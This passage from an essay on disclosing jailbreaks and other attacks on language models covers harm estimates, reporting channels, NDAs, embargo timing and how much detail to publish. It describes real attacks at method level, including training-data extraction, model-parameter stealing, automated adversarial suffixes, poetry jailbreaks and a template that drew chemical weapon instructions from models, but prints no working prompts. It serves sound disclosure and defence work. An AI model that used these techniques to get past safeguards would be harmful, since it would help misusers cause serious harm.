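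When a prompt is already all over social media, withholding another copy protects nobody, so the harm estimate shouldn't exclude the existing literature entirely. Predictions about what other researchers will publish are a much weaker reason to discount the harm, because those researchers may be waiting for the same excuse. A finder can reasonably count what is already public and ignore what she only expects others to publish. A conference or funder setting rules for many papers should add up the papers' effects.

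### How misuse safety cases turn effort into risk

Developers face a related problem when showing that their safeguards are good enough. Testers may report that a jailbreak took 50 hours to find, but that figure is not a measure of how much harm the safeguards prevent. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how a developer could connect the two. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

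The developer has experts write a representative set of harmful requests, then pays testers to get them answered. For each tester it records how many requests succeeded as the hours went by. A separate test estimates how much time attackers would lose to account bans. The developer then combines these results with expert estimates of how many novices would attempt the misuse each year (*a*), the damage from each success (*D*), how long people would persist, and how their chance of success grows with time. The yearly risk is

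*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* days and *f*(*t*) describes how many people would persist for that long. The integral is simply the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers.

Safeguards enter the model as lost time. Suppose an attacker can usefully make *Q* requests a day, and getting around the safeguards for *r* requests takes *E*(*r*) extra days. Then

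*p*(with safeguards, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *p*(without safeguards, after *r*/*Q* days)

In a hypothetical case, 100 novices try each year. Half give up after 30 days and half after 90. Without safeguards they make two requests a day, and their chance of success is 0% after 10 days, 10% after 30 and 30% after 90. That gives 5 successes from the first half and 15 from the second, for a total of 20. If getting around the safeguards adds a day to each request, each request takes three times as long. Novices then achieve in 30 days what previously took 10, and in 90 days what previously took 30, so the number of successes falls to 5.

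Suppose someone now publishes a universal jailbreak that anyone can paste. Each request no longer takes an extra day, and the number of successes returns to 20, so publication has added 15. The developer would also subtract the successes that novices would have had with no AI at all, but publication doesn't change that number, so the finder doesn't need it.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and concede that some are false, although they think developers can make all of them cautious. The first three are that novices need at least two weeks to succeed, that attempts are independent, and that the number of attempts is fixed and spread evenly over the year. The other three are that the AI matters only by changing how long the work takes, that attackers would make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and that attackers would gain nothing from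 exceeding a set number of requests a day.

They also simulated a universal jailbreak appearing after a model's release. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans. A developer that responded within a month would have been fast enough. But they assumed that a released jailbreak would not change how many people try or when. This seriously limits the simulation's use in disclosure decisions, since publicity may attract new attackers. In its summary of the work, the AI Security Institute expects the number of people trying to evade safeguards to grow after release. If publication doubled the attempts in the invented case, it would add 35 successes instead of 15.

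The method calls for testers who are more skilled than novices, so that the developer overestimates how many attackers succeed. This is cautious for the developer but can mislead the finder, because overestimating how many attackers would succeed without publication makes publication look less harmful than it is. In the invented case, if novices took two extra days per request instead of one, fewer than 5 would succeed without the jailbreak, and publishing it would add more than 15 successes.

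The model also leaves out specialists, because it defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and say it is hard to apply where a few requests are enough to cause serious harm. The model is most useful for slow projects such as making a biological weapon, and much less useful for an intrusion that could be over in hours.

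### Why the skill barrier argues both ways

People who want to publish an easy attack often argue that others will find it anyway, while people who want to withhold it argue that most readers could use it. Both may be right, because "easy" can mean easy to discover or easy to reproduce. Ease of discovery raises *p*₀, which reduces the harm that publication adds, while ease of reproduction raises *p*₁, which increases it. Publication therefore adds the most harm when an attack is hard to discover but easy to reproduce, such as a prompt that took experts months to find but that anyone can paste.

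Software offers some evidence on how often people rediscover a flaw. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that 12.7% of the flaws in its data had been discovered more than once, with rates of 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. According to CyberScoop, a study by the think tank RAND found that others discover about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws within a year, and only 40% within 14 years. AI tools may since have raised these rates. In the mailing-list discussion that Stanley started, Douglas Bagnall estimated in May 2026 that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once.

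Even the highest of these rates would not make it safe to publish the prompt in the example. If there were a one-in-three chance that the prompt would become just as widely available anyway, the expected number of added successes would fall from 6,449 to about 4,300. The chance would have to be 99.75% for the number to fall to 16, the figure for the algorithm. The calculation also understates the harm that publication would add, because someone who rediscovers an attack may report it or keep it to themselves, and neither gives it to 10,000 novices.

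The rediscovery argument is much stronger when attackers have easy alternatives. Timm and colleagues point out that someone stopped by one model's safeguards can try another model, and two of the four they tested were easy to jailbreak. If one of those two gives equally useful help, publishing a jailbreak for a better-defended competitor adds less harm than it seems to. But most novices lack the toolkit that made those jailbreaks easy to find. The finder should also check that the more easily jailbroken model is as capable at the task.

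The few people who can use a hard attack may include state agencies and well-funded criminals, who could do far more harm than thousands of novices. Their small number is therefore less reassuring than it would be if all attackers were about equally dangerous. In the example, publishing the algorithm adds 6 successes by specialists, compared with 9 for the prompt. If only specialists' successes are counted, the skill barrier reduces the added harm by just a third.

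Highly capable attackers are also the most likely to have the attack already, or not to need it. A state agency with its own experts may gain nothing from a paper that repeats what they know. The main concern is specialists in the "Goldilocks zone", who could use the idea but would not have thought of it. A reproduction test cannot show how many there are, because it measures whether people can carry out the attack with the paper, not whether they could have done so without it. Before showing the draft to a few independent experts, the finder could ask them how they would attack the same system. If several describe her method, specialists probably gain little from publication. If none do, she has less reason to be reassured by how few people could use it.

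## Reporting to developers and agreeing on an embargo

After estimating the harm from publication, researchers still have to decide how to deal with the companies whose models are vulnerable. They usually take these steps in this order: choose a reporting channel, send enough detail for the developer to reproduce the attack, notify every other affected developer, agree on a publication date, check the fix against variants, and publish. The skill needed to reproduce an attack should influence every step, but it often hasn't. Two early cases with very different attacks followed almost the same timetable.

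### Two 90-day embargoes

Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, recovered more than ten thousand passages of ChatGPT's training data. Anyone could repeat the attack by typing one short instruction. A few months later, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered one layer of the parameters of two OpenAI models through the company's ordinary API. This attack took some linear algebra and working code. The dates below come mainly from the teams' online summaries, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* and the post that accompanied the second paper.

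| | Training data from ChatGPT | Part of a production model |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Odd behaviour on 11 July 2023, understood on 31 July | Method known in 2020, recognised as practical in October 2023 |
| Report | 30 August 2023 | December 2023 |
| Publication | 28 November 2023 | March 2024 |
| Cost of the attack | About $200 | $4 and $12 for the layer in two older models; an estimated $2,000 to $8,000 for newer ones |
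| Fix | Easy to block the instruction, hard to fix the weakness | Google and OpenAI restricted their interfaces |
| Withheld | Little, since the team printed the instruction | The size of the GPT-3.5 models |

The attack that was easy to repeat had been hard to find, and as far as the team could tell, none of the roughly 100 million people who used ChatGPT every week had noticed the problem. Two teams found the attack that took more mathematics. On 14 March 2024, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) described the same weakness and estimated GPT-3.5's embedding size at about 4,096. OpenAI had asked Carlini's team not to publish that figure, so withholding it kept it out of public discussion only briefly.

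A ninety-day embargo suited the model theft attack fairly well. Removing the relevant interface option would have stopped the attack, but customers had legitimate uses for it, so the companies compromised by restricting the use of two options together. The team estimated that the attack is about ten times cheaper with both options, so the change made it much more expensive but not impossible. The team waited to publish until both companies had acted.

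The same period suited the ChatGPT attack less well. OpenAI could have blocked the instruction with a filter within days, but it could not have stopped the model from memorising its training data within an embargo of a few months. The later conference paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), describes two different attacks that recover training data, which supports the team's view that blocking one prompt would leave the weakness in place. The team also spent a month turning its finding into a draft paper before telling OpenAI. Because the attack was so easy to repeat, a one-page warning at the start of August would have been better.

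### Choosing a channel

Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that, in August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. More channels exist now, but many companies still have none.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026 and uses policy data up to August 2025. Of the companies studied, 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers classed 17% as explaining how to report AI flaws, 44% as accepting reports without mentioning AI, and 39% as rejecting AI reports or having no channel.

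Companies that mentioned AI flaws treated some attacks very differently from others. Of the policies that mentioned each attack, 9 of 10 accepted reports of model extraction and 10 of 14 accepted reports of prompt injection, but only 3 of 11 (27%) accepted reports of jailbreaks. Most companies had no stated position, so the 27% does not represent the whole industry. The pattern still makes commercial sense, since model extraction threatens the company's own property. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only "a user's own session", but this overlooks the people that user may go on to harm.

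Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the leading developers' reporting channels in August 2026. The table combines their account with Anthropic's pages *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* and *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, and with OpenAI's (2026) announcement of a safety bounty.

| Channel | What it accepts | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological bounty | Universal jailbreaks from accepted applicants | Secrecy agreement; up to $35,000 |
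| Anthropic, public form | Universal jailbreaks that reveal information on biological threats | None given for replies or publication |
| Anthropic, hacking programme for Claude Fable 5 | Hacking jailbreaks from anyone | No secrecy agreement and no payment; finder and company coordinate the timing of publication |
| OpenAI, biological bounty | Jailbreaks from accepted applicants | Secrecy agreement |
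| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Abuse and safety risks, even if they are not security flaws | Open to the public since March 2026 |
| Google | Feedback on individual answers inside the product | No acknowledgement or tracking |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Model problems sent to a safety email address | Outside the bounty programme |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak involving biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's public form and an email address for jailbreak reports are exceptions, at least for biology, though researchers who use them may not get an answer. Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers who study AI flaws did not know what reporting options were available, particularly at OpenAI and Anthropic.

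If anyone could copy the attack, speed matters most. The finder should use the official channel and, if nobody acknowledges the report within a few days, contact the safety team directly or go through a coordinator such as CERT/CC. If she asks for a contact on social media, she should not hint at the method. If only experts can repeat the attack, reaching someone who can understand it matters more than saving a few days, because a general support team may close the report when its first attempt to reproduce the attack fails.

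### The dispute over non-disclosure agreements

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that binds the finder to secrecy. Participants in Anthropic's biological programme may say that the programme exists and that they are in it, but they need the company's consent to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". This restriction has no end date. OpenAI's NDA for its biological bounty covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

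Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these terms protect companies' reputations more than the public. Officials and users cannot learn how often safeguards fail or how quickly companies fix them, and someone who finds a flaw may not be free to warn another company whose model shares it. Faced with a choice between permanent silence and no recognised channel, some people post their jailbreaks on social media and others stop looking for them. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation about its own faults, especially when it may not pay.

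The companies have good reasons for some secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a jailbreak published before the fix can help someone do serious harm. Participants also see material that outsiders do not, including Anthropic's set of harmful biological test questions and details of its safeguards. In one round of the programme, described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, participants tested classifiers the company had not yet released. Fixes are also often narrow, so even a blocked prompt may need to stay secret.

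These reasons justify keeping the prompt, the answers and the test questions secret for a long time, but not hiding that a jailbreak existed, how many kinds of request it worked on, or that the company took five weeks to block it. When Anthropic finds flaws in other organisations' software, it generally aims to publish details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for others, or after a patch, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. Software flaws are easier to fix completely, so the same dates need not apply to jailbreaks, but the comparison makes a secrecy agreement with no end date harder to defend.

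A company can run an open reporting channel, as Anthropic does with its hacking programme for Fable 5. Anyone may submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA and may also report it to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference from the biological programme to pressure from the US government rather than to the severity of the risk. Pressure probably explains the timing, but there is also a relevant difference in the risks, because defenders can patch software that a jailbroken model helps to attack but have no equivalent fix for a pathogen.

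Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise in which the NDA still covers full prompts and harmful answers, but the finder may publish a general account after a fix or an agreed period. The agreement would also let her inform governments and other affected developers. This meets the strongest concerns on both sides, although how much a general account can include depends on the attack. It can explain the idea behind a method that takes weeks of engineering to rebuild, but if the whole attack can be described in one sentence, explaining the idea reveals the attack, so the account should cover only the effects and the company's response.

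A finder who already has a jailbreak should read a bounty's terms before submitting it, since accepting payment may mean giving up the right to discuss it. If she wants to publish, she can instead report it through an open channel and propose terms in writing.

### Legal risk and safe harbour

Testing a company's model without permission can break its terms of use and, in some countries, the law. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) examined the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*. They thought fooling a model with altered inputs was unlikely to create liability, because the tester doesn't bypass an access barrier or damage anything. They considered it riskier to copy a model using its answers in regions where courts treated a breach of the terms of use as unauthorised access, since those terms often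 forbid reverse engineering.

They expected the Supreme Court to adopt a narrower reading in the pending case *Van Buren v. United States*, and in 2021 it did. The ruling reduced the risk of prosecution for misusing access that a person legitimately has. Companies can still close accounts or sue for breach of contract, and the ruling has no force outside the United States.

A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found such a promise in 18% of policies that did not mention AI and in more than twice that share of policies that did. In its security bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic promises not to sue over good-faith research but keeps sole discretion over what counts as good faith. It also excludes jailbreaks from the bounty but invites people to report them by email. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that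 when a programme excludes jailbreaks, its safe harbour may not clearly protect the people who report them.

Written permission is the best protection, and Carlini's team obtained it from OpenAI before extracting any parameters. Permission is more important for a difficult attack, which may take months and hundreds of thousands of suspicious queries to develop. Someone who finds an easy jailbreak by chance has usually done little testing, and can limit her exposure by stopping once she has enough evidence to report. Some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are illegal to possess for any purpose, so a tester should get specific advice before attempting anything that might produce them. Only one of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed offered guidance on this.

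### Sending a report the developer can reproduce

Developers may reject a report if they cannot make the attack work. Five of the policy statements that Piao and colleagues collected gave lack of reproducibility as a reason for excluding AI flaws. Anthropic's security bounty requires a working proof of concept and pays nothing for reports too vague to reproduce.

The finder should therefore send the developer much more than she plans to publish. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model's version, how the user reached it (through the website, the programming interface or another company's product) and the user's location, but most forms only have a field for the model's name. A useful report also includes the dates of testing, the exact inputs, a few of the model's complete answers, and who else knows about the attack. The finder should send dangerous answers through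 an encrypted channel to a person who has agreed to receive them.

A report to a developer should also state how many attempts were made and how many succeeded. If an attack works on one independent attempt in ten, a developer needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A developer who stopped after five attempts would see no successes in 59% of cases and might close the report.

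If the attack is a prompt that anyone can paste in, the report can be a page long and should go out the day the finder confirms the attack. The report of an attack that is difficult to reproduce needs to include working code, logs and an offer of help, because the developer may be unable to reproduce the attack from a written description. The finder can also include the results of her own reproduction test, because a developer deciding how urgently to respond needs to know whether outsiders would take minutes or weeks to reproduce the attack.

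### Notifying every affected developer

Carlini and colleagues notified every service they knew to be vulnerable. They also notified several popular services that were not vulnerable, because a variant of the attack might work there. Nasr and colleagues sent drafts to the creators of all the public models they studied, although the ChatGPT attack did not work on any other production model they tested. A finder can follow their example by trying the attack, where she has permission, on the main competing models and on products built from the same weights.

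The finder of an easily copied prompt should report it to all affected developers on the same day. If one company blocks the prompt weeks before the others hear about it, news of the change may lead attackers to the companies that are still exposed. Developers whose models resist the prompt need only a description of the weakness, and not sending them the prompt limits the number of copies. If an attack is difficult to reproduce, smaller developers may lack the staff to rebuild it from a description, so they may need the finder's code to test whether they are vulnerable.

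This work falls on the finder because companies do not pass reports on by default. She may have to complete several forms with different questions. The forms Longpre and colleagues surveyed ranged from 7 fields, on one of OpenAI's, to 53, on the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. Their system, FLARE-AI, has six required fields and can send one standardised report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases. They designed it after consulting 49 experts, and some security researchers tested it by filing flaws they had already found. A finder can also use it just to write the report and then send it herself.

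FLARE-AI can pass reports directly into CERT/CC's coordination process, and two of its authors work at CERT. For an attack that affects many companies, a coordinator can find the right contacts, give everyone the same date and prevent any one company from suppressing the report. But CERT/CC cannot make a developer respond, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that FLARE-AI is at an early stage and depends on the companies' cooperation. They also want members of the Frontier Model Forum to make more use of their existing agreement to share information on flaws. The finder can ask the first developer to share the report under that agreement, but she should confirm that the others have received it.

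### Setting the date when nobody can fully fix the flaw

Notice periods for attacks on AI have varied widely. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024), which copied commercial models that turn text into numbers for search, gave Cohere and OpenAI just over a month's notice before publication. The team withheld its code and the copied models but offered other researchers access on request. The notice for Boundary Point Jailbreaking was at least six weeks, and Nasr's and Carlini's teams each allowed 90 days.

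If no complete fix exists, the finder should propose a calendar date for publication in her first message, based on what developers can usefully do by then. Developers can block known versions of the attack, search their records for earlier use, monitor accounts for the pattern and restrict the riskiest functions. In its security policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. Without an agreed date, they could be left waiting indefinitely.

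The date also has to allow for leaks. Suppose that each month there is a chance *r* that an outsider finds and spreads the attack, and a chance *q* that any one informed developer leaks it. If these events are independent, the chance that the attack is still secret after *t* months with *n* developers informed is

*S* = (1 − *r*)^*t* × (1 − *q*)^(*nt*)

With invented values of 5% for *r* and 2% for *q*, the secret has an 81% chance of lasting three months if one developer knows and a 63% chance if five know. Shortening the embargo is a better way to improve those odds than leaving out four vulnerable companies, since five developers given six weeks keep the secret about as reliably as one given three months.

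The skill needed to reproduce an attack affects how much harm a leak could do. Anyone can use a leaked prompt that only has to be pasted in, so the developers need to act within days, and the finder has good reason to withhold the prompt even after the embargo ends. If beginners could easily discover the same prompt, the finder should also shorten the embargo, because someone else may find it first. Some open-source maintainers now distrust long embargoes for much the same reason. A difficult method gives developers more time, which they may need just to reproduce the attack. But better AI agents could make the method easier for others to reproduce, so difficulty is a weak reason for a year-long embargo.

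A finder can reconcile these aims by setting separate dates for releasing the general account and the working material. The schedule below uses illustrative dates for a hypothetical jailbreak that anyone can paste. It works on three companies' models, and none of the companies can fully fix it.

| Day | What the finder does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Sends all three companies the prompt and proposes day 45 for a general account |
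| 5 | Asks CERT/CC to contact any company that has not replied |
| 21 | Tests each company's first changes with new variants |
| 35 | Sends all three the draft and asks for factual corrections and security objections |
| 45 | Publishes the effects, the models tested and each company's response |
| 90 | Reviews whether to release the method, keeping the prompt private while variants still work |

If experts would need weeks to rebuild a method, the account published on day 45 could explain the main idea, and the decision on releasing the code could wait for a later review.

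One slow company should not hold up the rest. An extension is reasonable if a developer names the remaining work and a completion date, for example two more weeks to deploy a classifier it has already trained. "We are still investigating" is not enough after six weeks. If the finder learns on day 30 that a fourth company is vulnerable, she can delay the general account by a week or two, or leave out anything that would identify the method until that company has had time to respond.

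The agreement should also cover what happens if the attack becomes public early. At that point, staying silent mostly keeps users and other developers uninformed, so the finder can immediately publish a warning and any useful precautions, without adding details that were not in the leak.

### Checking the fix and publishing

Before the agreed date, the finder should test the fix against variants of the attack, preferably including some written by someone who did not invent it. Even if 12 independently chosen variants all fail, up to 22% of similar variants could still work, at 95% confidence. An AI agent can produce a hundred more with little effort, and if those all fail too, that upper limit falls below 3%.

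The most informative variants of an easy prompt are simple ones that an ordinary user might try, such as a change of wording or language. A difficult attack often depends on a search that generates new inputs, so replaying the old inputs shows very little. The finder has to run the whole search again, and should ask the developer to exempt her account from bans but record how soon she would have been banned. Otherwise, if the attack fails, she cannot tell whether the model resisted it or the company closed her account.

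If variants of the attack still work after a fix, the researcher should tell the developers and describe the flaw as partly fixed when she publishes. The published account should give the date of each report, the model versions tested, what each developer changed and when, and whether any company failed to reply. These details give credit to a company that fixed the problem in four days, and they help the next person who finds a jailbreak see which reporting channels produced a response.

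## Choosing which details to publish

When an embargo ends, the affected developers already have the whole attack, but the finder can still withhold parts of it from the public. She can announce only that a flaw exists, publish everything, including a prompt that anyone can paste, or publish something in between. Each further detail makes the attack easier to repeat, but also makes her claims easier to check and helps others build defences.

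### What each level of release gives away

| What she publishes | Who can repeat the attack from it | What others lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the flaw | Almost nobody, though attackers learn that a search may pay off | Users and other developers have no reason to look for the problem |
| Results by model | Almost nobody, though attackers learn which model to try | Customers and officials cannot compare products |
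| General idea | Anyone, if the idea is simple; otherwise experts who can work out the rest | Other developers don't know what to test, and reviewers cannot judge whether the attack is new |
| Algorithm | Experts, and increasingly people with AI agents | Researchers cannot check the explanation or build on it |
| Code | People who can install and run software | Checking the results takes much longer, and two teams may test different versions of the attack |
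| Working prompts | Anyone, for as long as the prompts work | Nobody outside can test a fix on the original inputs |
| Harmful outputs | Nobody, though the text may itself be dangerous | Nobody outside can judge whether the answers were useful |

The details that most reduce the difficulty of reproducing an attack vary from one attack to another. If an attack can be described in one sentence, the general idea reveals nearly everything and the code adds little. The AI Security Institute could publish the central idea of Boundary Point Jailbreaking because making the attack work in practice depended on the code and engineering details. A reproduction test with two versions of the draft can show which details make the biggest difference.

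Official bodies also publish the general ideas behind attacks. CERT/CC issued a notice about two jailbreaks that worked, with almost the same wording, on several companies' services. It summarised the idea behind each one in a sentence or two. Developers whom the finders had never contacted could then test their own models, and any other reader could try the ideas too.

### An attack released in full

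Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, described an automated way to produce jailbreaks and released the code. They argued that the method was simple to implement, that similar ones had already appeared, and that "any dedicated team" would eventually discover it. They also thought publishing would add little harm for the time being, because people were already sharing handwritten jailbreaks widely. They told the affected companies before publishing and expected the paper's examples to stop working.

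The two arguments apply to different attackers. A dedicated team has the skill to find the method without help, and a novice in 2023 could copy a handwritten jailbreak instead. Together, the arguments made a good case for publishing at the time. But Zou and colleagues expected the risks to grow as more people used language models and the models began to act on their own, so the same reasoning would not automatically justify publishing an attack on a current model.

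The release helped both developers and people designing new attacks. According to DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025), major developers now regularly use attacks of this type to test and train their models. A team in Italy also used this type of attack as the starting point for a new one. Publicity did not produce a complete fix. In The Irish Times' *Fooling AI with poetry* (2026), Matt Fredrikson, who worked on the 2023 paper and now runs a company that secures AI systems, said that determined people can still get past the safeguards, "sometimes without significant effort".

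### An easy attack with the prompts withheld

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) at Icaro Lab in Rome found that harmful requests written as poetry often got past safeguards. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* reports an average success rate of 62% for 20 handwritten prompts tested on 25 models from nine companies. The team named the technique in the title and published the results for each model, with a harmless verse as an illustration, but withheld the prompts.

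The team told Wired that the verse was "too dangerous to share with the public", according to Engadget's *AI chatbots can be tricked with poetry to ignore their safety guardrails*. But Matteo Prandi, one of the researchers, also said the poems were something "that almost everybody can do", according to Futurism's *Under Wraps*. Another member of the team told DW that no specialist writer had helped. The team notified all the companies before publishing, and only Anthropic replied, according to eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks*.

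If almost anybody can write such a prompt, a reader who knows the title doesn't need the originals. The paper has some evidence on how much the originals matter. When the team had a language model convert 1,200 standard harmful requests, the average success rate rose from about 8% to 43%. The converting model had five of the handwritten prompts to imitate, so an outsider with only the paper might do worse. But the team tried each converted request only once per target model, while an attacker can try again.

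Withholding the prompts therefore probably prevented very little harm. It had some value, because the prompts contained specific requests about weapons and hacking, and the least persistent misusers might not bother to write their own. A team that considered the attack both dangerous and easy had a stronger reason to delay publishing the idea than to withhold the prompts. During that delay, however, developers outside the nine companies would not have known to test for the attack.

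### A jailbreak made from a research tool

Barton-Cooper faced a similar decision over an attack he had not set out to create. In August 2025 he was working at MATS, a research training programme, on ways to detect AI agents that secretly misbehave. He needed realistic examples to train the detectors, so he built software to generate them and planned to publish the code.

On 9 September he began to wonder whether someone could misuse one of the prompts in that code. Within two to three hours he had turned it into a template that reliably made one model answer any harmful question he inserted. In about three days of testing, he found that it worked unchanged on three of the four leading models he tried. Later tests used 179 requests about weapons and hacking on 23 models. The template succeeded at least 84% of the time on the nine most vulnerable models and never on several recent Anthropic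 ones.

He began reporting the template to developers that month. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that in October he sent xAI screenshots that included partly redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Some developers have since fixed the problem, but others have released new models that were still vulnerable.

In 2026, Barton-Cooper published the results for each model, short redacted extracts from the answers, and a list of the known techniques that the template combined. He withheld the template and how he had combined the techniques. He also tested which parts mattered most by removing them one at a time, but published those results with the parts numbered instead of named. Affected developers and government AI safety institutes can ask for the full version.

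He said he published this much because every technique was already in the literature, the results would help developers and inform the public, the template would stay private, and he had first told every developer he could reach. He remained unsure how much detail was safe, because a reader might be able to build a similar template and attackers might use the results to find the weakest models. He was somewhat reassured that FAR.AI had already published its own findings in comparable detail.

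The danger came from combining the techniques, as in FAR.AI's tests, so publishing the combination could add risk even if every technique was already public. Barton-Cooper's decision to withhold it suggests that he saw this. Another jailbreaker had independently posted a prompt that used a similar approach, so some attackers probably already had an equivalent. But people who had missed that post, or could not adapt it, would still have gained from a ready-made template.

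If he had released the software as planned, he would have unintentionally published a prompt that someone could turn into a universal jailbreak with two or three hours' work, and no developer would have received a warning. Researchers should therefore spend an afternoon trying to misuse any tool designed to make models misbehave before they release it, preferably with an AI agent's help. This applies to data generators and automated testing software as well as to collections of attack prompts. If they manage to misuse the tool, they can often remove one prompt and still publish the rest of the code.

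### When withholding details helps

These cases suggest that withholding a detail protects the public only if readers would struggle to replace it. Readers could write their own prompts for the poetry attack, but to replace Barton-Cooper's template they would have to choose from a list of techniques, combine them and test the result. FAR.AI did this cheaply with a random search, but it used a toolkit that most novices don't have. Withholding the template therefore hinders novices much more than experts.

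Zou and colleagues called their algorithm straightforward to implement. If they were right, withholding the code would have delayed a capable reader by perhaps days or weeks, while every defender who wanted to test a model would have had to write their own. AI agents have since reduced both the delay and the extra work.

How much a delay matters also depends on the attacker's plans. If a reproduction test shows that withholding the prompt delays each attacker by about two hours, that may discourage people who act on a whim, but it will not stop someone who plans to spend months on a weapon.

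### Whether to name the most vulnerable models

Publishing results for each named model puts pressure on developers without revealing how the attack works. FAR.AI's leaderboard was the first systematic comparison of the misuse safeguards that leading developers deploy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. If a paper calls the models A, B and C, neither a company buying a model for its customers nor an official can tell which developers are careless.

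The same results can also help attackers choose a target, though how much depends on what else is public. Someone who already has a working prompt can paste it into ten chatbots in ten minutes and learn which are vulnerable, so a published ranking saves them almost no time. The ranking is more useful to someone who still has to find a prompt, because it shows which model they are most likely to succeed against, and it is especially useful if the most vulnerable model is also very capable. Naming models is therefore riskiest when the finder withholds the attack and the developer is about to fix the vulnerability. Waiting a few weeks to name them removes much of that risk.

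Rankings can mislead the public too. Bisconti and colleagues gave each model the 20 handwritten prompts once. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all of them and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano answered none, a difference far too large to be chance. But the rates for two Claude models, 45% and 35%, differ by only two prompts. Even a model that answered none could, at 95% confidence, have a true rate as high as almost 14% on similar prompts. The researchers suggest that small models may refuse more often because they do not understand the request, in which case a low rate is not evidence of good safeguards.

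Results go out of date as well. In autumn 2025 Barton-Cooper found Grok 4 among the easiest models to jailbreak with his template. The later Grok 4.5 gave only one harmful answer to the 179 requests, and that one was incomplete. A reader who relied on the old result would have avoided a model that had become much more resistant to this attack. (FAR.AI still found many other universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, so a reader who relied only on the new result would have been wrong in the other direction.)

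It is usually better to name the models, with exact versions and test dates, once their developers have had a fair notice period. A developer should not gain anonymity by ignoring a report. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, takes a similar approach to ordinary faults in a model's behaviour. Among other things, its staff consider whether public knowledge would help consumers choose safer products without giving attackers meaningful help. Consumer choice matters less for jailbreaks than for a chatbot that encourages self-harm, because the people at risk from a jailbreak may not be customers.

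### What other researchers lose

Scientists normally have to let others check their results, but nobody else can fully check an attack whose prompts and answers are secret. Schneier, who argued in 2001 for full disclosure of software flaws, also disagreed with the poetry team's decision to withhold data, writing that "They should release their data" (Schneier, in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*).

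Outsiders have good reasons to want the poetry paper's data. In the abstract, the automatically converted requests succeed up to 18 times as often as the originals, but in the introduction the figure is up to three times. The results for at least one model support the higher figure. The grading is a more important reason, because the researchers counted an answer as unsafe if it contained harmful instructions or merely engaged compliantly with a harmful request. Souly and colleagues showed that counting compliance can greatly overstate an attack's success, so some of the answers behind the 62% may have been useless to an attacker. Five people helped check the grading on 600 answers, but without seeing the answers, nobody outside the team can tell how many would have helped an attacker.

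This uncertainty affects the disclosure decision. If most of the answers were vacuous, the prompts were not very dangerous and the team could have published them. If the answers were as dangerous as the team believed, the case for withholding the idea was stronger. The lab belongs to DexAI, an AI company that Bisconti co-founded, and a company that works on AI safety can benefit from an alarming result. An independent check is more valuable for that reason, though the conflict of interest does not make the result wrong.

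Withholding attack prompts also makes defences hard to compare. If a developer's filter blocks every poem her staff can write, the filter may be good, or her staff may write worse prompts than the Italian team did. She cannot tell which without the original 20 poems. Another developer using different poems may report a much lower attack success rate for a filter that is no better.

A finder can reduce these losses without releasing the attack. She can publish the grading instructions, the number of attempts and the results for every request, along with harmless prompts of the same form. An outside specialist can read complete answers in private and publish a judgement. For Barton-Cooper's jailbreak, an expert biologist reviewed a sample of the answers and found some instructions incomplete or scientifically wrong, but still judged that the models had given extensive, actionable detail on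 dangerous subjects. The finder can also publish a cryptographic hash of the withheld prompts, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If she releases the prompts later, readers can use the hash to confirm that they are the ones she tested.

### What conferences require

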